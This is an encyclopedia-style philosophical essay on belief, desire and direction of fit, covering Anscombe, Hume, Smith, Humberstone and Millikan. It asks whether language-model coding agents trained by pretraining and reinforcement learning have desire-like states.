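# Belief, desire and direction of fit in AI systems

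## Beliefs, desires and the AI systems in question

People ordinarily explain an action by citing a belief about how things are and a desire for things to be a certain way. In an example from the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science's entry on belief, Sydney walks to the fridge because she wants a beer and thinks there is one in it. Both states of mind matter to the explanation, since she would have gone to the shop if she had thought the fridge was empty, and stayed on the sofa if she had wanted nothing.

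Suppose a user asks an AI coding agent, a program that lets a language model operate a computer, to fix a bug. The agent edits a file and then runs the test suite, a set of small checks that show whether the software works. The belief part of an explanation like the one for Sydney is easy to give, because the agent has read the project's files and something in it carries the information that a test suite exists and that running it will show whether the fix succeeded. It is harder to say what plays the role of Sydney's desire. It might be the user's request, which is still part of the text the model processes, a lasting effect of training that rewarded passing tests, or a state inside the network that represents working software as the thing to bring about. Or there might be no such state, only a very good estimate of what a competent programmer's session would contain next.

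Philosophers have long disagreed about whether human action requires both beliefs and desires. Most of the terms used to discuss these states in AI systems come from that dispute.

### Belief, desire and direction of fit

What a person believes or desires is a proposition, roughly what a that-clause expresses. The same proposition can be believed or desired. Sydney believes that there is beer in the fridge, while her flatmate, who drank the last bottle, only wants it to be true. Since the content is the same, believing and desiring must differ in some other way. Many philosophers and cognitive scientists look for the difference in the state's functional role, meaning what typically causes the state and what it causes, in behaviour and in the rest of the mind.

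On this approach, a belief is a state that typically arises from evidence and leads its owner to act in ways that would satisfy her desires if the belief were true. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Desire* (2009), the most widely held theory of desire is that to desire something is to be disposed to take whatever actions one believes are likely to bring it about. Without the reference to belief, any disposition to bring something about would count as a desire for it, so a woman who stutters would count as desiring to stutter. Similarly, an agent might run tests after every edit simply because its training text nearly always shows a test run at that point, which would be closer to a tic than a desire. It would show something closer to a desire if it learned that the test suite was broken and looked for another way to check the repair. The rest of the discussion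 leaves out consciousness and felt urges, which some theories of desire treat as central, because the question is about functional role.

The standard illustration of the difference in role comes from Elizabeth Anscombe's *Intention* (1957). A man goes round a town with a shopping list, and a detective follows him and writes down what he buys. The two lists may be identical. Suppose both include "butter" but the man has put margarine in his basket. The detective has made a mistake in the record and should correct it. The shopper would put nothing right by changing "butter" to "margarine" on his list, because his mistake lies in what he bought. As Michael Thompson summarises the example in the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Anscombe, Gertrude Elizabeth Margaret (1919–2001)* (1998), the detective deals with a mismatch by altering the list, and the shopper by altering the contents of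 the basket.

Direction of fit is the name for this difference: it concerns which of the two, the state or the world, is to change when they do not match. Beliefs resemble the detective's record and have a mind-to-world direction of fit, so that in a mismatch the state is to change. Desires resemble the shopper's list and have a world-to-mind direction of fit, so that the world is to change. Hence the usual pair of terms, as in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Propositional Attitudes*: a belief is true or false, while a desire is satisfied or unsatisfied. When Sydney opens the fridge and finds it empty, her belief goes at once and her desire for a beer survives. (Whether "is to change" describes what such states cause or what ought to happen to them is a matter of dispute.)

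In Anscombe's example, nobody could tell the shopper's list from the detective's record by reading them, because the difference lies in how the two people use them. Similarly, a researcher who finds a pattern of activity in a network that represents "all tests pass" cannot tell from the content alone whether the pattern works as a record or as a list.

The Humean theory of motivation, named after David Hume, holds that every action requires both a desire and a belief, and that no belief can take the place of a desire. *The Humean Theory of Motivation Reformulated and Defended* (Sinhababu, 2009) sets out a version in which desire is necessary for action, and the only other mental state necessary is a belief about means to ends.

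Anti-Humeans deny this and hold that a belief, especially a moral belief, can move someone to act without any prior desire. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Moral Motivation* (2006), some think the belief moves the person directly, while others think it first produces a desire and the two together produce the action.

Humeans differ on how widely their theory applies, and this determines how far an AI system could count as evidence against it. Some regard the theory as a conceptual truth about action that applies to every possible agent. If they are right, a system without desires does not act, even if it appears to. Sinhababu claims only that the theory is true of human beings and the actions they are psychologically capable of, and thinks it is not a necessary truth, so an AI agent that acted on beliefs alone would not refute his version.

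### How base models, post-training and reinforcement learning work

A language model is a neural network that takes in a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and puts out a probability for every token in its vocabulary, as an estimate of which comes next. Millière and Buckner (2026), in *The Philosophy of Language Models*, write this as

$$P(\text{token}_i \mid \text{token}_1, \ldots, \text{token}_{i-1})$$

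and give the example of "To be or not to", after which a model might assign the highest probability to "be". In pretraining, developers run the network over a corpus that often contains trillions of words. At each position an algorithm compares the network's probabilities with the token that actually follows and adjusts the network's internal weights to make that token more probable. The usual measure of error is the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gave to the right token. A network that gave "be" a probability of 0.8 incurs an error of about 0.22, and one that gave it 0.1 incurs about 2.3. The result of all this is a base model.

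To produce text, a separate, ordinary program called the sampler picks a token using the network's probabilities, appends it to the sequence and feeds the longer sequence back into the network. At a temperature setting of 1, the sampler draws tokens at random in proportion to their probabilities, and near 0 it picks the most probable token almost every time. Because the output depends on both the network and the sampler, attributing an action to one part of the system takes some care even at this basic level.

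A base model continues whatever text it receives. Given a question, it may produce an answer, or five more questions in the style of a quiz sheet. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a guide to reinforcement learning for language models, puts it this way: "A base model does not answer you." In pretraining, every mismatch between estimate and text leads to a change in the network and never in the text, so the base model looks much like the detective. The resemblance is suggestive, but it concerns the training procedure. Millière and Buckner warn against inferring, from the fact that prediction error shaped a system, that predicting tokens is all the system does. They call this inference the redescription fallacy.

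Post-training turns the base model into an assistant or an agent. It usually begins with supervised fine-tuning, in which developers train the model to imitate good responses to instructions. The next stage uses human preferences. In the common version that *From Tokens To Agents* (2026) describes, a second network, the reward model, learns from thousands of ranked comparisons to score responses as people would. The language model then generates responses, the reward model scores them, and training makes the high-scoring ones more probable. A further stage replaces human judgement with a program that checks whether the answer to a mathematical problem is right or whether code passes its tests.

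The last two stages often use reinforcement learning, a method much older than language models. In its textbook setting, an agent and an environment take turns. The agent takes an action $a$ in the environment's current state $s$, and the environment then moves to a new state and returns a number, the reward. The agent's policy, $\pi(a \mid s)$, gives the probability that it takes action $a$ in state $s$. Training adjusts the policy to make the expected total reward large. It usually discounts later rewards, multiplying a reward $n$ steps away by $\gamma^n$, where $\gamma$ is between 0 and 1. In a maze where the reward is 1 at the exit and 0 at every other square, with $\gamma = 0.9$, an exit ten steps away is worth about 0.35 and one five steps away about 0.59, so training favours short routes.

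The result of such training depends on the system's design. One kind of maze-solver keeps a map and a separate list of the reward for each square, and uses both to work out its route. One might call the map its beliefs and the list its desires. Another kind learns only a table that assigns a move to each square. Following the table leads to the exit just as reliably, but the table has no entry for the exit as a goal and no map separate from the moves.

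A language model fits the same scheme. The state is the text so far, the action is the next token, and the reward might be 1 if the tests pass at the end and 0 if they fail. The policy is the network's probability distribution over next tokens, which pretraining produced as an estimate of how existing text continues. The network outputs a list of probabilities both before and after reinforcement learning. A probability of 0.9 for the token that starts a test run can be interpreted as a claim about how the text continues or as a strong tendency to start the test run. Much of the disagreement about desires in language models is about whether reinforcement learning changes anything beyond how we interpret these probabilities.

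Today's systems combine all of these stages, and the boundaries between them have blurred. *Priming Base Models for Agentic Post-Training* (Singhal, Jennings and colleagues, 2026) reports that frontier models now include a "midtraining" stage between pretraining and post-training. In the paper's own recipe, developed at the chip company NVIDIA, this stage covers hundreds of billions of tokens of code repositories, commit histories and build logs, plus a small share of records of AI agents at work. A model trained this way has seen text of agents running tests before anyone rewards it for passing them.

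When the model is in use, a surrounding program connects it to tools. If the model produces text in an agreed format, the program runs that text as a command and adds the result to the sequence. The model then continues from there. If the result shows that two tests failed, the model may well produce another edit. These loops can run for a long time. Anthropic reports that its model Claude Mythos 5 carried out genomics research over more than a week of largely autonomous work, assembling cell data from 138 animal species and training a machine-learning model. Something has to keep such work on course as results come in and estimates change. It could be a state in the network or a paragraph of instructions that the model rereads at every step.

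### One kind of state, or two?

Whether such systems have beliefs and desires is contested, and the case for belief is stronger. Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, put 16 differently worded requests to a range of models about each of 500 cases in three settings: screening for kidney disease, the deduction game Werewolf, and forecasts of social-science experiments. They then tested whether a single number per case, which they interpreted as the model's degree of belief, predicted its other answers. For highly capable models, the predictions put answers in the right order roughly 80 to 95 per cent of the time, but they were much less accurate for weaker models. Many of the requests, however, specified the preferences. A model might be told that a missed case of kidney disease is twice as bad as a false alarm, so it should act whenever the probability $p$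 of disease is above one third ($2p > 1 - p$). Such results are good evidence that a belief-like quantity guides the models' choices, but poor evidence about what guides those choices when nobody has specified the payoffs.

Desires are harder to identify. An observer can usually assume that an animal has some interest in food, safety and mates, and infer its beliefs from its behaviour. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) points out that a language model's goals and beliefs are both in doubt, so its behaviour can be interpreted in many ways. In *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, Goldstein and Levinstein (2024) accept that the models have rich internal representations but doubt whether these guide behaviour stably enough across prompts to count as beliefs or desires. The philosopher Patrick Butlin, whose account Millière and Buckner summarise, accepts that many agents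 built on language models pursue goals. He argues that to have desires, a system must also use its goals in practical reasoning and must have acquired a coherent set of them through learning, whereas most current agents get theirs from designers.

*AI Wellbeing* (2025) argues the opposite, that language agents can have both beliefs and desires on a wide range of theories. Part of its case is that designers build these agents to store sentences that play the roles everyday psychology gives to beliefs and desires. This may make desires too easy to find, because labeling a stored sentence a "goal" doesn't settle whether the agent uses it to guide action, as a shopper uses a list, or whether the model only takes it into account, like any other text, when predicting what comes next.

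Someone who grants that these systems have states with content can still ask whether they have beliefs and desires as separate kinds of state, a single kind that does both jobs, or only states that describe. The main positions differ over what plays the role of Sydney's wanting when the agent runs its tests.

- Humeans look for a separate state with a world-to-mind direction of fit, alongside whatever the agent believes about the code.
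- Anti-Humeans allow that one state may both represent how things are and move its owner to act; J. E. J. Altham called such a state a "besire".
- Defenders of the desire-as-belief thesis hold that a rational agent desires working software exactly as much as it believes working software to be good.
- In predictive processing, a theory of the brain, a desire is a prediction that the system makes true by acting.
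- In control as inference, a method from machine learning, the system takes success as given and asks which actions are then probable, so that the goal enters as a condition on a probability.
- On the last view, a next-token predictor has only describing states, and any goals in its output belong to the people or characters whose text it continues.

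## What "direction of fit" means, and the objections to it

When a belief does not match the world, the belief, rather than the world, "is to change". This could mean that the belief ought to change, that it tends to change, that its owner intends it to change, or that changing in such cases is part of what beliefs are for. Philosophers have defended all four readings. The choice matters for applying the idea to machines, because a system might have dispositions without intentions, or a history of selection without being subject to any norm.

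*Direction of fit and the grammar of attitude reports* (Grano 2026) traces the term "direction of fit" to J. L. Austin, who used it in 1953 in a somewhat different sense from today's. John Searle's *Intentionality* (1983) did most to make it common in the philosophy of mind. The usual labels can mislead. *Mental Capacities and Their Imperfect Exercises* (Frost 2012) points out that anyone who takes "mind-to-world" as a direction of causation will get it backwards, because in perception the world causally influences the mind.

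### What ought to change

Later writers often quote Mark Platts's description of the distinction in *Ways of Meaning* (1979). In that passage, beliefs aim at truth, falsity is "a decisive failing in a belief", and people should discard false beliefs. Desires aim at realization, but being unfulfilled is not yet a failing in a desire, and the world, "crudely, should be changed to fit with our desires". Platts did not endorse the distinction, because he suspected that every desire contains elements of belief. Searle explains it in terms of responsibility. On his version, a belief is responsible for matching the world, but when a desire goes unfulfilled the fault lies, "so to speak", with the world.

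The normative reading handles irrational beliefs well. If a father has heard his son confess but still thinks him innocent, his attitude counts as a belief on this reading because he ought to give it up, whether or not he ever does.

It is hard to say where the "ought" comes from. Searle treated direction of fit as a primitive notion and did not try to explain it. Frost works through the candidates, and most of them fail for desire. If a man wants to commit a murder out of mere curiosity, it is not true that the world morally ought to change to suit him. If the "ought" comes from reasons for action, then every desire, however vicious, gives its owner a reason to satisfy it, which is a strong claim to build into a definition. Other candidates fail for belief. A false belief might be wonderful for everyone, or help someone survive, and it would still be mistaken.

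That leaves a standard of correctness that doesn't imply an "ought", like the one a score sets for a performance of Beethoven's Hammerklavier sonata. A pianist who plays wrong notes to amuse her friends plays the piece incorrectly, but she may be doing nothing she ought not to do. In this sense, a belief is correct if and only if it is true, and what a desire is about is correct if and only if it matches the desire. The curious murderer is then not a problem for this view, because a world without his murder fails to match his desire without anyone having to regret it.

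But the standard does not apply equally to the two sides. Anscombe imagined a man who sets out to buy shark tackle in Oxford, where no shop sells it. A false belief always exists to be criticised, but this man never buys anything, so there is no purchase to be correct or incorrect. A defender of direction of fit could reply that the mismatch is the fact that he has bought no tackle. Frost notes that this reply counts such absences among the things in the world, which no defender has wanted to do.

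### What tends to change

Smith (1987), in *The Humean Theory of Motivation*, tried to explain direction of fit without the "ought". Sobel and Copp (2001), in *Against direction of fit accounts of belief and desire*, discuss the formulation in his later book, *The Moral Problem* (1994). On that formulation, a belief that $p$ tends to lapse when its owner has a perception whose content is not-$p$. A desire that $p$ tends to survive such a perception, and it disposes its owner to make $p$ true. This is what happens to Sydney at the empty fridge. According to Law (2007), in *The Irrelevance of Direction of Fit*, Smith avoided normative terms because he wanted to use his account in an analysis of normative judgement, which would have been circular if the account already included norms. His account is also attractive in practice because an experimenter could try the test on any system, including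 a language model, if she could identify its states and vary its inputs.

The test is supposed to show whether an existing state is a belief that $p$ or a desire that $p$ by what happens to it when the person has a perception that not $p$. Sobel and Copp describe people whose beliefs would fail the test. Fred is sure it will not rain, and he stays sure when he sees enormous black clouds coming and agrees that it looks like rain. Nicole still believes in God, although she grants that the problem of evil makes it appear that God does not exist. By Smith's test, Fred and Nicole would merely be wishing for the things they say they believe. Jim is certain that 2 + 2 = 4, and it seems that no appearance would even tend to shake his certainty.

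Desires can fail the test too. Sue supports the 49ers, an American football team, only while they are winning. If she sees them start to lose, she stops wanting them to win. It would be odd to conclude that she never wanted them to win and only believed that they would. Law adds a case from the economist Amartya Sen, who reported that Indian women typically rated their health as better than men rated theirs, although the women were no healthier. Sen suggested that the women were more content because they knew that health care was less available to them. If so, their desire for better care had faded because they could see they would not get it.

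An obvious reply is that Smith says only that a belief "tends to" lapse. A belief might keep that tendency while something else stops it from lapsing, just as sugar is still soluble when the water is too saturated to dissolve it. Law rejects this reply. He imagines drawing two lines, finding by measurement that they are equal, and then adding the marks at the ends that produce the Müller-Lyer illusion. The lines now look unequal to him, but he still believes that they are equal, and he sees no reason to suppose that this belief has any tendency to lapse. Sobel and Copp make the same point about experienced drivers, who see what looks like a puddle on a hot road but have no tendency to stop believing that the road is dry.

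These illusion cases are not quite decisive. A defender can say that knowing about the illusion keeps the belief from changing, just as saturation keeps the sugar from dissolving, and that if Law forgot having measured the lines, he would soon change his mind. Jim's belief that 2 + 2 = 4 is harder to explain this way, because it is difficult to say what he would have to lose before an appearance began to count against it.

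For troublesome desires, Smith suggested also looking at betting behaviour. Someone who desires that $p$ will be willing to buy tickets in a lottery with $p$ as the prize. Sobel and Copp answer that many things people want could not be the prize in a lottery. Sue, for example, wants the 49ers to beat their opponents in a real contest. If an official awarded them the "win" because she held the right ticket, she would not be getting what she wants.

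Sobel and Copp's second objection concerns the perception itself. We would not say that someone perceives that the road is wet unless she believes that it is wet. So if the test uses a perception *that* not-$p$, it already includes a belief and cannot be used to explain what beliefs are. This is presumably why Smith wrote of a perception "with the content that" not-$p$, which someone can have while dismissing it as an illusion. But once she can dismiss the perception, it no longer tends to make her give up her belief that $p$. The definition therefore needs a state that is not a belief but affects other beliefs exactly as a contrary belief would.

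They find no way round this. The definition could require a perception that the person counts as evidence against $p$, but to count something as evidence is to hold a belief about it. Or it could allow any state with the content that not-$p$, provided that such states drive out only beliefs. That fails because a new desire not to visit Paris tends to drive out an intention to visit Paris, and an intention is not a belief. Settled contentment with never having seen Paris likewise tends to drive out the desire to see it.

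How serious the circularity is depends on what Smith was trying to do. Lloyd Humberstone thought it harmless because, in his view, Smith was not trying to analyse the concept of belief. Sobel and Copp disagree, because Smith presents his account as an answer to the question "What is a desire?" Functionalism offers a more promising way out. Functionalists commonly define several mental states together, by their relations to one another and to perception and behaviour, so it does no harm that each definition mentions the others. Sobel and Copp leave room for a functionalism of this sort, but it would distinguish beliefs from desires by many differences in role, including the inferences they enter into, and not just by their response to a contrary perception. Smith himself was not far from this position. Frost points to a footnote in which Smith recommends speaking directly about patterns of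 dispositions, because talk of direction of fit is often too loose.

*A State of Besire* (2021) keeps the dispositional approach but changes the test. A state is belief-like if it tends to lapse given evidence that not-$p$, and desire-like if it tends to persist. When Brown's boss tells him that he will not get a raise, Brown stops believing that he will, but he may go on hoping until his next pay cheque arrives. Hope can persist despite strong evidence but lapses given conclusive evidence, so it passes both tests. The revision describes ordinary belief better than the original, but it does not answer the charge of circularity, since evidence affects Brown's attitudes only if he takes it to be evidence.

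### What the owner intends

Humberstone, in *Direction of Fit* (1992), was dissatisfied with an "ought" of unknown origin and looked for its source in the person's own mind. On his proposal, what gives a state its direction of fit is a second-order intention, that is, an intention about one's own beliefs and desires:

$$\text{for beliefs:}\quad \text{Intend}(\neg Bp \,/\, \neg p)$$

$$\text{for desires:}\quad \text{Intend}(p \,/\, Wp)$$

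Here $Bp$ stands for believing that $p$, $Wp$ for wanting or intending that $p$ or favouring it in some other way, and the stroke for "given that". A believer intends not to believe that $p$, given that $p$ is false. Someone with a desire intends that $p$ come about, given that she wants it. This gives the right answer about the man with the shopping list and explains why it is right. Buying margarine was a mistake because he intended the basket to match the list, and a false belief is a mistake because the believer intended to have no false beliefs.

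The proposal does not account well for desires that people disown. A man trying to give up smoking may badly want a cigarette but have no intention of getting one. Humberstone saw the problem and conceded that "intend" was too strong, but did not supply a better word. Frost considers the alternatives and notes that Humberstone himself had argued against replacing intention with desire or valuing. That leaves an otherwise unknown attitude that sets a standard without committing anyone to it.

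Humberstone's account may also demand too much of simple creatures. A mouse that expects food behind a door presumably has something like a belief, and a newborn baby wants milk. But to intend not to believe falsehoods, the mouse would need the ideas of belief and falsehood. A base model would likewise need intentions about its own estimates before any of them could count as beliefs. Humberstone could say that the standard applies to the mouse even though it has no such intention, but he would then give up the claim that the standard comes from the owner's intentions, which was the advantage of his account over those of Platts and Searle.

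Even for adult human beings, the account is circular. Intentions have a world-to-mind direction of fit, so explaining direction of fit by intentions assumes one of the two directions it is meant to explain. Taken strictly, the formula for desires also leads to a regress, because it covers intentions too. The second-order intention would need a third-order intention to give it its direction of fit, and so on. Humberstone was aware of the circularity and offered a partial defence of circular explanations. Gregory (2012), in *Changing direction on direction of fit*, argues that Humberstone's analysis also faces a problem similar to the standard objection to Smith's.

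### What the state was selected to do

Ruth Millikan's theory of representation relies on the fact that a thing can have a function it cannot perform, as a heart that cannot pump still has the function of pumping. Millikan (1995), in *Pushmi-Pullyu Representations*, explains the "proper function" of a type of thing as, roughly, what things of that type have been doing that explains why they continue to be reproduced. They need not do it often. The eyeblink reflex has the function of keeping foreign matter out of the eye, although it may go off uselessly many times for every time it protects the eye. Roloff, in *The Indispensability of Relational, Adapted, and Derived Proper Functions*, brings out the difference from Smith's approach. On Millikan's theory, a thing has a function because its ancestors were selected for having certain effects, not because it has a certain disposition.

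In Millikan's terms, a state is directive when its function is to guide the mechanisms that use it so that they bring about what it represents. A blueprint does this for builders, and desires do it for people. She calls a state descriptive when the mechanisms that use it can do their own work, in the way they were designed to, only if what it represents is so. If Susan's belief that there is an umbrella in the hall closet is to help her stay dry, there must be an umbrella there. *Millikan's teleosemantic machinery* restates the contrast in terms of the part of a system that produces a sign and the part that consumes it. The producer has to make a descriptive sign match the world so that the consumer can do its job, whereas the consumer has to make the world match a directive sign.

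Most of the cases that are problems for Smith's account are not problems for this one. Perhaps the vast majority of desires are never satisfied, and some, like the desire to square the circle, never could be. They are still desires, because they come from a system whose function is to produce desires that would benefit the person if fulfilled and, when circumstances allow, to move her to fulfil them. Fred's belief about the rain can likewise be useless in its present form and still be the product of a system for tracking the weather. An earlier paper, *In Defense of Proper Functions* (Millikan 1989), makes the general claim that definitions of function that leave out history cannot deal adequately with things that are unable to perform their functions.

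One might ask how a thought that nobody has had before can have been selected for anything. Millikan answers that such a thought, for example the desire to climb Mount Everest backward, inherits a function from the mechanism that produced it. Similarly, a chameleon may turn a shade that no chameleon has ever been, but the colour still has the function of hiding the chameleon because that is the function of the colour-changing mechanism.

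The best-known objection to historical theories comes from a thought experiment by Donald Davidson. Lightning strikes a swamp and by coincidence assembles an exact physical copy of a man, which behaves just as he would have. The copy has no history, so nothing in it has a function, and on a theory like Millikan's it would have no beliefs or desires even when it walks to the fridge and looks for a beer. Most people find this hard to accept. Millikan can reply that she is offering something closer to a theoretical definition than an analysis of the everyday concept, just as chemists who discovered what water is were not bound by what people would have said about imaginary liquids. How convincing this reply is depends on whether functions explain enough about actual creatures to make up for the odd result. The question is less hypothetical for artificial systems, because training a network might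 count as the right kind of history.

Another objection to evolutionary accounts, from Frost, is that false beliefs may sometimes be better for survival than true ones. This is a problem for anyone who equates correct beliefs with useful ones, but Millikan does not. She needs only that true beliefs were useful often enough to explain why people have belief-forming mechanisms at all.

### Giving up the metaphor

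After many failed attempts to define direction of fit, some philosophers have concluded that there is nothing to define. Milliken (not the Millikan of the theory of functions) holds in *In a Fitter Direction* (2008) that the metaphor misleads people into looking for a single fundamental contrast between belief and desire, when the two play complicated roles and no such contrast is likely to be found. Sobel and Copp reach much the same view and suggest that direction of fit may be only a metaphor that gives an intuitive sense of the difference.

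Frost argues for a stronger claim. If there are two directions of fit, they should be one relation with its terms reversed, so that mind ought to fit world in one case and world ought to fit mind in the other. The shark-tackle case already suggests that they are not related in this way. The states also differ in what they can be about. People can believe almost any proposition, including that 2 + 2 = 4, but they can only intend to do something. A theorist could preserve the symmetry by letting desire-like states have any content, but would then lose the special connection with action that made those states worth picking out.

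Frost traces these differences to a confusion about who is supposed to respond to the "ought". A man who can no longer get into last year's jeans may exclaim that they ought to fit him. As a criticism of the jeans, this is petulant, because jeans cannot notice a demand and act on it. A believer can respond by revising a belief, and an agent can respond by acting. So on the practical side we assess a person's action, which is hardly the world as opposed to the mind. Anscombe's wording supports this, since she wrote that the mistake is "in the man's performance". Frost takes her to be comparing a kind of mental state, the belief, with a kind of event, the shopping trip, rather than comparing two kinds of mental state.

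This is a good argument against treating the two directions as mirror images. It is weaker against the modest use of the terms, which records only that false beliefs and unfulfilled desires call for different remedies. *A State of Besire* mentions a possible mixed account, with a norm for belief and a causal tendency for desire, but grants that the asymmetry might seem to be a problem. Frost would say that such an account gives two unrelated differences one name. Millikan's theory would fail the same demand for symmetry, because it explains directive and descriptive states in different ways, but she seems to have no need to meet it.

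Law accepts the distinction but denies that it helps the Humeans, who often argue that no belief can motivate by itself because no single state could have both directions of fit. He says this does not follow if direction of fit is understood normatively. Suppose someone offers you a vast sum of money if you can believe that pixies are marching along the nearest wall, and you succeed. You then have a reason to drop the belief, because the evidence is against it, and a reason to keep it, because of the money. Different kinds of norm can make conflicting demands on one state without contradiction, and Law thinks beliefs and desires are typically subject to different kinds of norm.

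His example shows a little less than he wants. A desire that pixies march along the wall would be expected to give you a reason to get them marching, whereas the money only gives you a reason to keep believing that they are. Still, the Humean now has to find another ground for saying that the two roles exclude each other. An appeal to Smith's dispositions would not be enough, even if they survived Sobel and Copp's objections. Smith's definition of desire has two parts, persisting and disposing to act, and Frost notes that it does not rule out a state that disposes its owner to act until a contrary perception makes it lapse.

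### Attempts at repair

One group of repairs keeps the norms but applies them to the person instead of the world. In *Normativity and the Metaphysics of Mind*, Zangwill defends "Normative Essentialism", the view that beliefs and desires have certain normative properties essentially. He had specified these properties in a 1998 paper, where a state is a belief that $p$ only if the perceptual experience that $p$ would make it rational, and a desire that $p$ only if it would, by itself, make it rational to intend to bring $p$ about.

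Sobel and Copp raise two objections. First, the "perceptual experience that $p$" has the same problem as Smith's perception, since an experience that someone takes to be an illusion does not make the matching belief rational. The second objection is about the order of explanation. Just as murders are wrong because of non-moral facts about those killings, they think evidence bears on a belief because of what a belief already is. Zangwill would deny any such prior fact about beliefs. Examples are unlikely to settle this disagreement about the nature of mind.

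On Gregory's account, beliefs are states that we have reason to change in light of the world, while desires give us reason to change the world. Paar (2025), in *Normative Direction of Fit in Fitting Attitude Theories of Value*, quotes Gregory's definition, on which a state is a desire that $p$ if, when $p$ is not the case, the state gives you a "subjective reason" to make $p$ the case. A subjective reason is, roughly, a reason from your own point of view, so the curious murderer's desire can give him one without making his crime worth committing in any sense others would have to recognise. Sue's case is also easy, because her desire gives her a reason for as long as it lasts. Paar argues that the account improves on Smith's and Humberstone's and goes well with theories that explain value in terms of reasons.

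Frost finds definitions of this general type circular, because they presuppose that we can already tell reasons for belief from reasons for action. The complaint about the order of explanation also applies. If someone asks why wanting a beer gives Sydney a reason to go to the fridge, when merely believing there is beer in the fridge does not, the natural answer is that the first state is a desire.

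In *Reconceiving Direction of Fit*, Archer argues that an attitude's direction of fit is the kind of inference it can enter into. He thinks other accounts have wrongly focused on whether an attitude must be given up when it turns out to be false. A lawyer can assume for the sake of argument that her client is guilty, and a child can fantasise about being a wizard. Both represent things as being a certain way, as beliefs do, yet neither has to give up the assumption or fantasy on learning that it is false. Archer concludes that beliefs are liable to revision because they aim at truth, not because of their direction of fit. Someone who believes that the office door is shut, and that the professor is away if it is shut, can validly infer that the professor is away. A desire that the door be shut allows no such inference. Someone playing Harry Potter at a fantasy convention can infer, within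 the fantasy, that Voldemort killed his parents, so fantasising has the same direction of fit as belief.

The proposal is weakest in explaining what makes an attitude fit for such inferences. Archer says that its content, taken together with the attitude, must be something that can be true or false. But direction of fit was originally supposed to explain why a belief can be true while a desire can only be satisfied, and Sobel and Copp object to one type of normative account for assuming this difference. The proposal works better as a description of how a state functions. If a coding agent combines "all tests pass" with "if all tests pass, the release can go ahead" and concludes that the release can go ahead, it is treating "all tests pass" as a record. If "all tests pass" leads the agent to do more debugging instead, it looks more like a shopping list.

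The linguist Friederike Moltmann offers another test, which Grano examines. On this test, an attitude has a mind-to-world direction of fit if it is correct exactly when what it represents is true. Calling an assumption correct means that things are as the speaker assumed, but calling a desire or a request correct does not mean that things are as desired or requested. The test groups assumptions with beliefs, as Archer wants, but not fantasies, because a fantasy is not incorrect just because it is false. Grano finds that pretending, dreaming and hope are problems for Moltmann's approach. *Pleasure and Desire*, which draws on cognitive science, claims that desires have correctness conditions too, and so have no world-to-mind direction of fit. It holds that a desire represents how good or bad an option would be for the creature. Even if that is right, Sydney's desire for a beer would be correct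 when a beer would do her good, whether or not she gets one, so it would still differ from a belief that there is a beer in the fridge.

The analyses therefore call for different evidence. The accounts of Platts and Searle, Zangwill, Gregory and Moltmann all need a norm, and applying them to a network would require an argument that the norm applies to it. Humberstone's account also needs a norm, but he derives it from the subject's present intentions. Millikan's needs a history, which for an artificial system would have to come from the record of its design and training. Smith's account and the version that replaces perceptions with evidence need only present dispositions. The same is true of Archer's if the inferences that matter are those a system actually makes, but if they are the inferences it would be right to make, his account needs a norm too.

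## The Humean view: action needs a belief and a separate desire

The claim that action requires two kinds of mental state is much older than the idea of direction of fit. In *Of the influencing motives of the will*, a section of the *Treatise of Human Nature* (1739–40), Hume argued that reason alone never moves anyone to act. He recognised two kinds of reasoning. Mathematical reasoning concerns relations between ideas, and people apply it only when they already have some purpose, as when a merchant adds up an account to find out what he must pay. Reasoning about causes shows what leads to what, but people wouldn't care to know this if they were indifferent to both the causes and the effects. Hume concluded that the impulse to act comes from the prospect of pleasure or pain, and reason only directs it.

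Hume inferred that reason cannot hold a passion back either. Only a contrary impulse could do that, and anything that can supply one could also move a person by itself. In this context he wrote that reason is, and ought only to be, "the slave of the passions". He still thought argument could change desires. A person stops longing for a fruit once convinced that it tastes bad, and loses interest in a means after learning that it will not work.

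Another of Hume's arguments has not lasted so well. He thought that a passion cannot conflict with the truth because it represents nothing. On his view, an angry man's anger no more refers to anything than his height does. But Sydney's desire is plainly a desire for something. Modern Humeans generally accept that desires have content and distinguish them from beliefs by direction of fit.

Davidson (2001) gives the pairing its usual modern form in the first essay of *Essays on Actions and Events*, originally published in 1963. His "primary reason" for an action consists of a pro attitude towards actions of some kind and a belief that this action is of that kind. Pro attitudes include wants, urges, moral views, aesthetic principles and economic prejudices. A person can have a pro attitude towards an action without judging it worthwhile. For example, a man might have a lifelong urge to drink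 a can of paint without ever thinking it worth doing, even as he gives in.

A primary reason explains an action under a particular description. Davidson imagines that he flips a switch to turn on the light, which also alerts a prowler he doesn't know is there. He performs only one action, but wanting the light on is his reason for flipping the switch and not for alerting the prowler.

Davidson also argued that the primary reason causes the action. People can have a reason to do something and do it, but not for that reason. A driver near a turning has a reason to raise his arm as a signal, but he may raise it to wave to a friend. Davidson saw no better account of the "because" in "he did it because he wanted to signal" than a causal one. Similarly, a coding agent's instructions may include "fix the bug" even if that instruction doesn't cause it to run the tests.

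### Smith's argument from goals

Davidson's account leaves open whether a belief could fill both places. Smith argued in 1987 that it could not. His argument is about motivating reasons, which explain why someone acted, as opposed to normative reasons, which would justify acting. Lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare illustrate the difference with a man standing on someone's foot. He has a normative reason to get off. His motivating reason for staying is that he wants to hurt the person and believes that this hurts. His drunkenness may explain why he thinks this is the best way to hurt them, but it is not a reason he acts on.

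Bromwich (2009), in *Clearing conceptual space for cognitivist motivational internalism*, sets out Smith's argument in three steps, which come to this:

1. To have a motivating reason is, among other things, to have a goal.
2. To have a goal is to be in a state that the world must fit.
3. To be in a state that the world must fit is to desire something.

So anyone who has a motivating reason has a desire. The argument is attractive because nobody could pursue a goal if they lost it on discovering that they hadn't reached it yet. Sydney, for example, kept her desire when the empty fridge made her give up her belief.

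Some critics reject the first step because they think people are moved by considerations, for example that a neighbour needs help, and not by their own states of mind. Smith (2024), in *Rethinking the Moral Problem*, grants that people who deliberate attend to such considerations. But he thinks a consideration moves them only because of their background desires and beliefs. He adds that creatures unable to deliberate also act, and that we still need states of mind to explain their actions.

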